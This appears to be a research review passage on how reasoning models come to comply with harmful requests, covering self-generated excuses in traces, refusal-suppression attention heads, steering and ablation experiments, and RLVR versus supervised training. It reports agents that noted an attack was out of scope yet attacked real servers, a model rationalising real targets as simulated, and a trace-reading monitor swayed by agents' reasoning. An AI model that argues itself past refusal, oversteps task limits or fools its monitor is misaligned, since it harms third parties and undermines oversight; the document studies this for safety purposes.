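In their main example, Yong and Bach followed s1.1-7B through a 26-sentence trace about building a website for a hate movement. The sixth sentence noted that promoting hate is illegal in many places. The seventh suggested a mock website for educational purposes. Later sentences supposed that the user was curious, or was a student researching extremism, and the trace ended with a plan for the site. Around the excuses, the compliance score rose and perceived harm fell. The fall appeared with both versions of the harm direction. (The paper's prose contradicts itself about the signs of the harm scores in this example, so the averages are better evidence.)

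Those averages come from 102 hand-labelled cases of self-jailbreaking in s1.1-7B. The researchers paused the trace at each excuse and regenerated that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as an excuse. The text before the sentence stayed the same, so any difference in the readings came from the sentence.

| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
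| Regenerated sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

All six types of excuse lowered perceived harm and raised compliance, though by different amounts. Perceived harm fell most after an assumption of good intent (−4.1) and least after speculation about a legal exception (−1.9). The smaller drop for legal exceptions makes sense, since an exception could make an act permissible without making it less harmful. Compliance rose most after the model treated the request as hypothetical (+4.4).

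The experiment shows that the excuse changes the readings, but not whether it changes the model's judgement of the request. A sentence about a student's research project has harmless content, so a direction that responds to how harmful the content is would shift at that sentence even if the model's verdict stayed the same. Taking readings on the same sentences in a model that goes on to refuse would help to separate a change in judgement from a response to content, as would a comparison with harmless sentences that offer no excuse.

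Yong and Bach also compared the readings rather than the answers, and did not report whether the model refused more often after they replaced the excuse.

### Bringing refusals back by raising perceived harm

Steering experiments give some evidence that a model's internal representations of harmfulness and compliance affect its answer. Yong and Bach let s1.1-7B write its justification for complying, then added the perceived-harmfulness direction at every layer as it continued. Without steering, about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning they accurately outlined how to carry out the request. Stronger steering produced more refusals, and so did steering against the compliance direction.

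In another version, they set the strength at each layer according to how far perceived harm had fallen there, so the intervention roughly undid the excuse's effect. In the published example, the trace about the hate website changed direction after the excuse. The model noted that the user might be planning something illegal and refused.

These results are evidence that harm recognition is not completely disconnected from refusal in s1.1-7B. Raising perceived harm in the middle of the trace brought refusals back, after the model had already written a reason to comply. This would not have happened if harm recognition could no longer lead to refusal.

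The paper does not report two useful controls. Steering along a random direction of the same size would show whether any disturbance that large makes the model abandon its plan. Steering on harmless requests would show whether the direction restores the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or makes it refuse more requests of every kind, as adding a refusal direction does.

### Recognition that holds when asked and falls during the trace

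Yong and Bach's two main findings seem to conflict. Reasoning models recognised the StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe when asked directly, but perceived harm fell in s1.1-7B as it reasoned about prompts from the same set.

The direct question is a weaker test than the 95 to 99% accuracy suggests, because all 313 prompts were harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The result makes erasure unlikely, especially alongside the remarks in the traces and Tsatsos's probes, but the evidence would be stronger if the models had also labelled harmless prompts correctly.

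Even if we take the result at face value, the classification question covers only the request as written, while perceived harm falls after the model has added something, such as the idea that the user works in security. It is consistent to judge a request dangerous from a stranger and less dangerous from a security tester, and it would be reasonable if the user had claimed to be one. On this account, the model still knows what is harmful, but it invents a fact and then reasons from it.

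However, the trace about the hate website doesn't fit this account well. The final answer began by stating that such a site is illegal and unethical, then gave instructions for a "mock" version. If perceived harm had fallen too low to trigger a refusal, we wouldn't expect the answer to open with a condemnation. The excuse seems to have given the model a version of the task that it treated as acceptable, without changing its judgment of the original request. That is closer to override than to rationalisation as defined at the start.

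Researchers could separate these possibilities by interrupting the trace just after an excuse and asking the model whether the original request is safe. If it now answered "safe", the excuse would have changed its judgement. If it still answered "unsafe", the fall in the reading would need another explanation. Yong and Bach asked their question only after the prompt, without a reasoning trace.

### Whether the excuse causes the harmful answer

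An excuse in a trace could have caused the model to comply, or it could justify an outcome that was already settled. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term post-hoc reasoning for the second case, where something fixes the model's answer before the trace begins. One established test, which researchers developed for ordinary questions, is to plant a mistake in the reasoning. If the model's answer follows from the mistake, the written reasoning affects the answer. If the model gives the correct answer anyway, its answer must have come from somewhere else. (The second outcome is usually preferable for the user, though it means that the trace doesn't explain the answer.)

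Researchers can test whether an excuse affects refusal by planting one, and several results show that this can make a model comply. Yong and Bach attached sentences written by s1.1-7B to harmful prompts for ordinary chat models, which then complied more often. These included the Qwen model that s1.1-7B came from, as well as models from the Gemma and Llama families. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, an argument at the start of the trace reversed 6 of 10 refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that holding the trace fixed removes much of the variation in whether a model refuses, which is consistent with these results.

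None of these quite shows that an excuse had this effect when the model produced it unprompted in its trace. In the test on chat models, the excuse was in the user's message, so they may have taken it as information about the user. Yamaguchi's result covers the whole trace, including the opening sentence, not just the excuse.

There is also evidence that an excuse can be an effect of compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave an example in which GPT-OSS-20B was asked to help set up an illegal drug laboratory. Normally the model cited OpenAI's policy in its trace and refused. When the researchers ablated a refusal direction, the model wrote in its trace that the user might be a scientist or an entrepreneur and that the laboratory might be a research facility. It also wrote that one phrase in the request sounded clandestine, but it then gave detailed help.

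This trace would probably count as self-jailbreaking, but the failure began when the researchers weakened refusal from outside, and the excuses appeared as a result. The excuses may then have helped lead the model to comply. This is only one example, though it resembles the after-the-fact justifications that Esakkiraja and colleagues saw in their tool-use experiment.

If reasoning training weakens refusal directly, the trace's arguments for complying could be a by-product. This explanation fits s1.1-7B's compliance score, which is already raised before the first word of its trace. It also fits the evidence from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that most changes of direction in a trace come after the outcome is settled.

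A trace that makes excuses for a harmful request also does not always end in compliance. After Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with a small amount of safety data, a repair covered in a later section, about 37% of the traces before its safe answers still contained self-jailbreaking. The retrained model's compliance score was lower, so the same kind of argument apparently had less effect on its answers.

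Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning models become much safer when forced to skip their reasoning. Yong and Bach offer this as further evidence that the trace plays a causal role, since a model without one can't reason itself into complying. But skipping the trace also makes the model begin its answer immediately, where its chat predecessor would have refused, so older refusal training may take effect again. Either effect could explain the improvement.

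An argument for complying may matter most when the model could still either comply or refuse. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) altered steps in reasoning traces and then tracked the model's activations along a safety direction. In hard cases, the alterations changed these activations for many later steps, which suggests that the model was using the altered text. The effect differed in easy cases. The experiment did not check whether the model ultimately refused, so it can't show that these changes affected the answer.

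The evidence suggests that excuses sometimes change the model's decision and often accompany one it was already likely to make. We don't yet know how often each happens in s1.1-7B. Yong and Bach's method could be extended to measure this by letting the model finish many times with the original excuse and with its replacement, then comparing the refusal rates. If the rates barely differed, the excuse would be mostly justification after the fact.

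### What a trace can show about recognition

Researchers call a trace faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. Traces are often unfaithful. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) summarises work by Chen and colleagues, who gave reasoning models hints to the answers of test questions. When a model had demonstrably used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only 25 to 39% of the time.

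A trace can also argue at length for an answer that came from such a hint. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) calls this motivated reasoning and tests whether a probe can predict it from activations just before the trace begins. According to *Committed Before Reasoning*, probes of this kind can match or beat monitors that read the whole trace. If the excuses in harmful traces arise the same way, a probe should be able to predict many of them before the trace begins. But hinted exam questions don't involve refusal training, so the result may not carry over.

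The hint experiments mostly show that traces leave things out, which is another reason not to conclude much from a trace that doesn't mention harm. They cast less doubt on a trace in which the model calls the request a serious crime, because the model must have processed something about the request to write that. The statement may still have no effect on what the model does next.

We would also need to know how often the model makes such remarks about harmless requests before treating them as evidence of recognition. A model that wrote "this might be illegal" about every request involving money would appear to recognise every fraud. Yong and Bach chose only unambiguously harmful prompts, so they have no rate for harmless prompts to compare with their 85% figure.

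*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) points out that a trace can be faithful, meaning it accurately records the model's reasoning, and still mislead a reader if that reasoning is motivated. Researchers trained models towards goals that conflicted with rules they received later, and the models wrote plausible justifications for breaking the rules while playing down the harm. (A later section compares this kind of training with others.) So if an excuse did cause s1.1-7B to comply, the argument would still be bad even though the trace recorded it faithfully.

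The opposite mismatch also occurs, with a safe trace followed by a harmful answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a trace, framed as academic research, in which the model correctly planned to leave out actual harmful content. Its answer nevertheless included abusive messages encouraging self-harm. WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated the trace safe and the answer harmful.

### Agents that noted a limit and crossed it

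A related failure occurs in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation that August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). *It's Just a Small Weapon* summarises the finding: the agents attacked even though their reasoning included the point that the attack was out of scope. The same paper cites an incident reported by Anthropic, in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets by arguing that they were simulated. The Claude case looks more like rationalisation, because attacking simulated targets would have done no harm.

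Breaking a task boundary differs from answering a harmful request. When a user asks for help with fraud, the request itself is harmful, and the model can avoid the harm by declining. The OpenAI agents were supposed to do their task, and the harm came from the method they chose. They should have kept to permitted methods, or stopped and reported that none worked. Many out-of-scope actions also hurt nobody, so a model can recognise that an action is out of scope without recognising it as harmful. Refusal training on harmful requests may therefore do little to prevent this failure, and a direction or probe computed from such requests may not detect it.

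The investigation also shows a practical problem with using traces as evidence. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators had too much material to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' reasoning often swayed it. A model that reads traces to find bad excuses may accept some of them, so it matters that Yong and Bach checked GPT-5's labels against 250 traces they had annotated themselves.

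## Refusal lost at the end of the reasoning

Many harmful answers follow reasoning traces that contain no excuse for complying, so something other than a written argument must be able to prevent refusal. Yin and colleagues proposed in October 2025 that a few attention heads override the refusal signal just before the answer begins. Their first piece of evidence is the sharp drop in their probe's reading at the tokens that close the reasoning, which they call the refusal cliff.

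### Following the refusal score along the trace

Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the reasoning model's own activations. Their examples of refusal were harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had declined. They counted a response as a refusal if its first 32 tokens contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Their examples of ordinary answering were harmless prompts and answers from UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations.

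Each example consisted of the prompt, the reasoning and the marker that ends the reasoning. The probe learned from the last layer's activations at the final token of that marker, just before the model writes the first word of its answer. The published settings (256 examples, batches of 256 and five passes through the data) allow only about five updates to the probe's weights. The probe still reached more than 95% accuracy, so the two groups must have been very easy to tell apart. Yin and colleagues report that it also did well on JailbreakBench, which it was not trained on.

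They then applied the probe at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. The probe outputs a probability, which they call the refusal score. Because traces differ in length, they rescaled token positions to run from 0 to 100.

When poorly aligned models are given harmful requests, the score rises gradually, plateaus, and falls abruptly at the end of the reasoning. The plateau is well above the average score for harmless prompts and about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. The fall occurs only at the closing marker and the line breaks around it, and it is larger in the deeper layers. R1-7B and R1-8B show this fall. Phi-4-Reasoning and the Qwen3 thinking models show little or no fall, and their scores sometimes rise as the reasoning ends.

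Whether Phi-4-Reasoning seems well aligned depends on the requests it receives. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* measured its harmful-compliance rate at 3.7% on AdvBench but 47.6% on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, which hide a harmful request inside a story or a pretext. If the cliff is how refusal fails, it should appear in Phi-4-Reasoning on the WildJailbreak prompts it complies with. Comparing those prompts with the ones it refuses would hold the model fixed, whereas Yin's comparison of weak and strong models can't separate the cliff from the other differences between them.

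The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. The score is the sigmoid of the logit, w·h + b. A fall in the logit from 8 to 3 lowers the score only from 0.9997 to 0.95, but another fall of 5, to −2, lowers it to 0.12. A refusal signal that weakened steadily through the trace could therefore look like a plateau followed by a cliff, if the plateau is near the top of the scale. Plotting the logits would show whether this happened.

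### Cutting the reasoning short

Yin and colleagues next cut the traces of R1-7B and R1-8B at progressively earlier points, inserted the closing marker, and made the models answer. As they removed more of the reasoning, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

Refusals became more frequent with the shortened traces even though the closing marker was still there, so the marker alone does not switch refusal off. Something in the reasoning text must contribute. The score climbs gradually, so it might also drop less after a shorter trace because it had not risen as high, but that wouldn't explain the increase in refusals.

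*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* also found that most models complied more as they kept more of their reasoning. When the researchers blocked the marker that ends the reasoning, forcing the models to continue past the point where they would have stopped, compliance changed very little. So the length of the reasoning probably doesn't explain the increase, and the content of the reasoning that a model writes on its own is a better candidate.

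That content could be a draft of the harmful answer or one of the excuses that Yong and Bach catalogued. Either would be consistent with the cliff. An excuse in the middle of a trace could affect the answer through attention heads that carry it to the closing tokens. Yin and colleagues didn't report which parts of the trace the relevant heads attend to, so their results don't show whether the override draws on excuses.

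### How much each attention head contributes

The closing tokens are nearly identical in every trace, so any difference between traces at those tokens must come from earlier text. Yin and colleagues therefore looked to the attention heads, which move information between tokens, for the cause of the drop in refusal.

To score a head, they took its output o at the closing position and converted it into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, using the layer's output weights W_O. They treated every other head in the layer as if it had produced nothing, then gave this vector to the refusal probe:

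s = w · (W_O o) + b

The score s omits the sigmoid, so it is a logit. A head with a high s pushes the reading towards refusal, and a head with a low s pushes it towards compliance. Every score includes the constant b, so a head that adds nothing scores b, which is the natural baseline.

Most heads hardly affected the reading, but a few scattered through the deeper layers strongly lowered it. Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads.

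A few heads could produce a cliff. For example, suppose the rest of the model contributes a total logit of 3 at the closing position, and two suppression heads contribute −3 and −2.

| Heads active at the closing position | Logit | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither suppression head | 3 | 0.95 |
| Only the head contributing −2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both suppression heads | −2 | 0.12 |

A combined contribution of −5 moves the score from near-certain refusal to near-certain compliance, even though everything that favoured refusal is still present. In disconnection, by contrast, the logit would be low even without the two heads, because nothing would have raised it.

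The scores count only a head's direct effect on the probe. They exclude indirect effects, such as how a head in layer 20 changes what later layers compute. They also exclude the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge they left largely unexplored.

### Removing the suppression heads

The probe scores only identify candidate heads. To test whether these heads affect behaviour, Yin and colleagues ablated those with the most negative scores by setting their output to zero, then rescaled the remaining output to keep its overall size stable. They used Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, to evaluate the answers.

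Ablating 3% of the heads brought harmful compliance below 10% on both JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. Without ablation, the rates for R1-8B and R1-7B were 32.0% and 31.2% on JailbreakBench, and 19.0% and 38.0% on WildJailbreak. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score at the last token. The researchers did not generate answers at that level, because removing so many heads can make the text collapse.

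The paper is unclear about what the 3% is a share of. Its abstract refers to 3% of the suppression heads, but the experiment seems to remove the most negative 3% of all a model's heads, which would be about 31 of the 1,024 in R1-8B.

This is stronger evidence of override than steering would be. Steering adds a refusal signal from outside, so the model needn't have had one. Ablation only takes something away, and the refusals that follow have to come from what is left. But three gaps in the experiment weaken the conclusion:

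- *Harmless requests.* The paper doesn't report whether the ablated models still answered them. Heads that help the model start an answer to anything would also lower the refusal score, and removing them might make the model decline everything. Override requires that the remaining signal distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.
- *Random heads.* Removing 31 other heads from the same layers would show how much of the effect comes from general damage. Yin and colleagues treat the refusal rate as 100% minus the harmful-compliance rate, so a broken, meaningless answer would count as a refusal.
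- *Timing.* The researchers chose the heads by their effect at the closing tokens, but their formula scales a head's output at every token, and they mention no restriction to the closing ones. An ablated model may therefore write a different trace from the first word onwards. If it does, the improvement in safety could come from the start of the reasoning.

The third gap matters most for locating where refusal is lost, because the ablation may show that these heads reduce refusal without showing that they do so at the end of the reasoning.

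Yin and colleagues raise two other difficulties. A single activation vector usually carries information for several tasks, so removing a head can damage abilities unrelated to refusal. Models also partly compensate for missing components, which makes an ablated head look less important than it was. For practical repair, they prefer retraining on examples with a large cliff, a method that a later section covers.

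An experiment on multiple-choice questions independently supports the general mechanism. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined why models answer dangerous multiple-choice questions that they would refuse as open questions, and found that the cause was mainly the instruction to reply with a single letter. When the researchers ablated the heads that drive the choice of letter, the estimated probability of refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. They also ran one of the missing controls, ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers, and the probability stayed near its starting level.

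In Llama, those answer-letter heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31, while the refusal signal for open questions builds up from layer 11. Evidently, a competing task that later layers promote can override refusal. But the effect was small, and even weaker in Qwen3-8B. The competing task also came from an explicit instruction, whereas the suppression heads in a distilled model would act on ordinary requests.

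### Does the plateau show an intention to refuse?

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse. The probe's training data alone can't support that interpretation, because it included no harmful requests that the model answered and no harmless ones that it refused. The probe could therefore have learned to detect dangerous topics instead. If so, the plateau shows that the model is still processing text about bombs or fraud, but it doesn't show whether the model was ever going to refuse.

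The comparisons in the paper don't resolve this. A topic detector would also score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, and would give similar scores to weak and strong models reasoning about the same crime. Yin and colleagues note that harmless prompts show no cliff even though they end with the same marker, but the scores on those prompts start low and have no room to drop.

A simple detector of dangerous topics can't explain the cliff either. The request is just as dangerous at the last token as it was ten tokens earlier, so the detector's score should stay high.

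The probe may instead respond to different things at different positions. It was trained at the position where the model chooses the first word of its answer, and the last layer's activations feed directly into that choice. The probe can therefore do well there by detecting that the next word will be "I'm" or "Sorry". In the middle of the trace, no answer is about to begin, and the same weights may respond mainly to dangerous content. The cliff would then mark where the probe switches from responding to the topic to responding to the opening word. It would appear even in a model that was always going to comply and had no refusal signal for any head to suppress.

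This would also explain why the drop grows in deeper layers, which are closest to where the model chooses the next word. And it would affect the head scores, because heads that favour an opening such as "Sure" or "Here" would look like refusal suppression heads.

Researchers can build a better refusal probe by training it on data in which topic is a less reliable guide to the label. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained one at the end of the reasoning on 5,234 responses to jailbreaks, harmless chat and harmless prompts that often provoke refusals. A language model labeled about 52% of the responses as refusals. The probe was right 89% of the time on test data, so activations at the end of the trace do predict refusal when the topic shortcut is weaker. This supports Yin's interpretation of the bottom of the cliff, but not of the plateau, which is the part in dispute.

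A stricter control compares harmful prompts only with other harmful prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) computed refusal directions by comparing prompts a model refused with prompts it answered, and one version used only harmful prompts. Nobody appears to have tracked such a direction along the reasoning traces of R1-7B or R1-8B. If it also plateaued at a high level before harmful answers, the case that the model really intends to refuse would be much stronger.

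Some evidence suggests that the reasoning trace carries more than topic. Yamaguchi and colleagues built one of their refusal directions by averaging activations over all the reasoning tokens and comparing prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered. Ablating this direction made reasoning models comply with harmful requests they had refused, so something in those activations affects refusal. But the prompts ranged from borderline to plainly harmful, and models refuse the most harmful ones most often, so the direction may partly reflect degree of harm.

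*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in code or cipher, points out that a model can fail to refuse either because its representation of harm has degraded or because later steps no longer use that representation. These causes need different remedies, but counting refusals can't distinguish them because the refusal rate is the same in both cases. The researchers tried to separate them with a probe transferred from another setting, then withdrew the attempt because the probe was defective.

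### Early and late accounts of the same models

Two other studies place the important event at the beginning of the trace. Yang and colleagues found onset refusal collapse there, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* could predict the outcome from that point. Neither study repeats Yin's measurements. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* describes its findings as complementary to the cliff, while Yang and colleagues cite the cliff only as another form of safety collapse.

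The disagreement is sharpest for R1-8B. In Yang's readings, the refusal signal drops at the first token. When the researchers prevented that drop with a specially trained token, the signal stayed higher for the rest of the trace, so without the token it must remain comparatively low. Yin's refusal score in the same model climbs during the same stretch and reaches the level of well-aligned models. The instruments differ in almost every respect:

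| | Yang and colleagues | *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplies the signal | Related chat model | The reasoning model itself | The reasoning model itself |
| What the signal separates | Activations with and without the chat model's refusal heads | Requests the model refused and requests it answered | Refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones |
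| Where it was fitted | All tokens of the prompt | First token of the trace | Last token of the closing marker |
| Layers | Average over all | Last | Last |
| Main result | Signal drops at the first token | First token predicts the outcome | Signal drops at the closing tokens |

Both readings could be correct if they measure different things. Yang's vectors come from heads that make a chat model refuse, so they may track refusal itself, while Yin's probe may track harm recognition until the closing tokens. In that case, R1-8B would recognise the harm throughout its reasoning but never develop a strong refusal signal. This would be a case of disconnection, and the cliff would be an artefact of the probe.

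But if the distilled models learned to refuse from DeepSeek-R1's traces, where refusal comes after some reasoning, they might represent a developing refusal in a way that a chat model's vectors don't capture. Yang's readings would then be too low in the body of the trace, and the cliff could be a true override.

R1-7B fits the late account somewhat better than the early one. Its onset drop was much smaller than R1-8B's, yet both models have a cliff and complied with almost the same share of JailbreakBench requests in Yin's tests. However, knowing only that both have a cliff is of little help in predicting how often each should comply.

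In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, the activations for refusals and compliant answers were far apart at both ends of the trace and close together in the middle. This pattern fits either interpretation of the cliff. If the plateau reflected an intention to refuse that all harmful requests shared, the two groups would stay close together until suppression separated them. They would also stay close together if the plateau reflected topic.

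The dip in the middle may itself be partly an artefact. The researchers divided the squared distance between the groups' average activations by the variation within each group:

J = ‖μ_refused − μ_answered‖² / variation within the groups

Nearly every trace begins with the same word, so the first token varies little. In the middle, one trace may be at "the" and another at "chemical", which increases the variation and lowers J even if the averages are just as far apart. A low J therefore doesn't show that the outcome has become unreadable. Training a new probe at each position and scoring it on held-out prompts would be a fairer test.

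The early account also concerns when the outcome becomes predictable, while the late account concerns which components produce it. An opening such as "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" could lead R1-8B to write several paragraphs of working steps. At the closing marker, the suppression heads could then draw on those steps and outweigh a refusal signal that was present all along. In that case, Yamaguchi's resampling would correctly show that the first sentence settled the outcome, and Yin's probe would also be correct in showing that refusal was lost at the end.

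Researchers could easily test that account by running Yin's probe on Yamaguchi's contrasting openings for the same request. If the start of the trace sets up the cliff, the probe should show a cliff after the compliant opening but not after the other. That result would connect the two findings, but it wouldn't settle whether the plateau reflects topic or intention, because the final drop would appear on either interpretation.

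### An experiment that could decide between them

To find out where refusal is lost, researchers would need to intervene at one point in the reasoning trace and leave the rest unchanged. R1-8B and R1-7B are the obvious models to test. The best requests are those that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, as in Yamaguchi's resampling experiments, because the topic is then the same in both outcomes.

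The researchers would collect traces that end in harmful answers and keep their text fixed. They would then ablate the suppression heads only at the closing tokens and let the model write its answer. They would also test matched harmless requests to check whether the model had started to decline everything, and ablate random heads from the same layers to measure the effect of ablation itself.

If the model now refused the harmful requests and still answered the harmless ones, a refusal signal specific to harm must have been available at the end of the trace. This would be a case of override, because the heads had outweighed that signal. The conclusion would rest on the model's answers, so it would hold whatever the probe was measuring.

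If the model still complied, Yin's original ablation must have worked by changing the reasoning trace. The next step would be to ablate the same heads only at the first token and let the model generate a new trace. If the model then refused, the heads would be acting at the start, as Yang's account holds, and the drop in refusal at the end would only reflect an outcome the reasoning had already produced.

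Both interventions might work. Yang's first-token experiments are already good evidence that a change at the start is sufficient. If a change at the closing tokens also works, then the outcome can still be reversed after hundreds of words of compliant reasoning, and the opening sentence in R1-8B makes a harmful answer likely but not inevitable.

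## Which kinds of training break the link

Refusal fails in R1-7B and R1-8B, but both learned to reason by imitating another model's traces. Reinforcement learning might damage refusal differently, or hardly at all. The most direct comparison so far found that supervised training on reasoning traces did far more damage than reinforcement learning, even though a reward for correct answers doesn't measure safety.

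### The models behind the internal evidence

The table sorts the main models in the internal studies by how they learned to reason.

| Model | How it learned to reason | What researchers found in it |
|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, R1-8B, R1-14B | Imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1 | The drop at the first token and, in the two smaller models, the refusal cliff |
| s1.1-7B | Imitating 1,000 worked problems | Changes in compliance and perceived harm around each excuse |
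| Phi-4-Reasoning | Imitating worked examples | An early signal that predicts the outcome, and little or no cliff |
| Qwen3-8B | Mainly distillation | The same early signal, and some variation between traces |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Supervised training, then preference optimisation and reinforcement learning | The same early signal |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reinforcement learning, with training on safety policies | The same early signal, but slower decisions |

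Most of this evidence comes from models trained to imitate written reasoning. Only the last two models in the table had much reinforcement learning, and both also had other training that could affect refusal. No model in the table is a chat model whose only further training was RLVR, so these studies can't show what RLVR does to the link between harm recognition and refusal.

### Reinforcement learning that left refusals mostly intact

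In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after each kind of training. They used 1,418 prompts from five datasets, covering hate speech, physical danger and other harms, and added an instruction to think step by step. One classifier labeled each answer as harmful or not, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1) across six models trained with RLVR. It rose by 24.8 points (22.7 to 26.7) across two models given supervised training on reasoning traces, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B. The harmfulness score barely changed after RLVR and rose by 0.83 after supervised training.

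The starting models differ in an important way that the averages don't show. The table gives the share of harmful answers on I-BeaverTails, the largest dataset (1,000 prompts).

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO algorithm) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
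| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1-32B) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The first three models in the table had no instruction tuning, so they had few refusals for further training to remove. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered most harmful requests before RLVR, and its two RLVR versions account for all of the average improvement. Across all five datasets, harmful answers fell by 9 and 20 points in those two models and rose by 1 to 4 points in the other four, as calculated from the published averages.

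The largest improvement came with REINFORCE++, which lowered the share of harmful answers on I-BeaverTails by almost 25 points. But the harmfulness score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76, so the model may have become worse at giving usable instructions without refusing more often.

In the three relevant models, which began as finished chat models, harmful answers rose by an average of 2.3 points across the five datasets, compared with about 25 points for the two supervised models. The 32-billion-parameter model's increase on I-BeaverTails, from 9.9% to 15.7%, is too large to be sampling noise, though its results on the other four datasets hardly changed. "RLVR maintains safety" slightly overstates these results, but RLVR did much less damage than supervised training from the same starting model.

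RLVR's good record could be partly due to its having changed the model less. Cho and colleagues trained their own RLVR models on school mathematics, stopped early, and report that this maintained or modestly improved reasoning. The s1.1 developers taught their model to write long traces, which changes its behavior on every prompt. A fairer test, which no one has yet run, would compare the two methods at equal gains in reasoning or at equal trace length.

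### A theorem about reweighting

Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why RLVR might preserve refusals. They assume a model chooses a path r, a general course of reasoning, and then writes it out as a response. For a given prompt, each path has fixed chances g(r) of earning the reward and s(r) of being safe.

RLVR tries to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the new probability of each path is

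p*(r) = p_start(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each path by a factor that depends only on its success. It can't create new paths, and safety doesn't appear in the formula at all.

In a hypothetical case with β = 1, a prompt has two equally likely paths, one safe and one unsafe, and only the unsafe path earns the reward.

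| Path | Starting probability | Success | Factor exp(g/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Unsafe | 0.50 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |

The factors average 1.86, so the safe path falls from 0.50 to 0.50 × 1.00 / 1.86 = 0.27, even though the reward did not measure safety. If the safe path had been the successful one, safety would have risen to 0.73. If both paths had succeeded equally often, the factors would have cancelled and safety would have stayed at 0.50.

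More generally, the change in safety equals the covariance between a path's safety and its factor, divided by the average factor. In the example, this is −0.43 / 1.86 = −0.23, which matches the fall in the table. When success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

The penalty offers little protection when they aren't independent. Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. With β = 0.001, the unsafe path's factor is e^1000, so the safe path would disappear at the optimum. Their worst-case bound on the change in safety is then 1, which permits anything from perfectly safe to perfectly unsafe. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the formula doesn't predict that the safe path will disappear in practice.

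### What the theorem leaves out

Harmful requests don't normally appear in mathematics training. If the reward program graded answers to a request for a bomb recipe, it would find no correct number and give every path a zero. Success would be constant across paths, so the theorem predicts no change on harmful prompts.

The theorem behind that prediction assumes that training can set the path probabilities for each prompt separately. No language model satisfies this assumption, because the weights that training adjusts on an algebra problem also help determine how the model answers a request for help building a bomb.

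Suppose a single weight controls how likely a model is to begin by treating a task as its own problem to solve, and that this opening helps with mathematics. RLVR might raise the opening's frequency from 50% to 90%. Because the weight acts on every prompt, the opening would also become more common on harmful requests, where the theorem predicts no change. In R1-8B, such openings often lead to compliance.

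The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point only on the prompts used in training, so a model can still drift on fraud while staying close to its old behaviour on algebra. As the theorem shows, a mathematics reward gives the model no incentive to comply with harmful requests, but compliance may still arise as a side effect. Only measurements on trained models can show how large that effect is.

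### Models trained only by reinforcement learning

Some measurements are less reassuring than Cho's. Yong and Bach list UniReason and Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning as trained with reinforcement learning only, and both were among the nine reasoning models that answered most of the harmful requests in their tests. UniReason's training used about 47,000 mathematics problems. Both models also wrote their own justifications for complying, so this behavior isn't limited to models trained to imitate reasoning traces from other sources.

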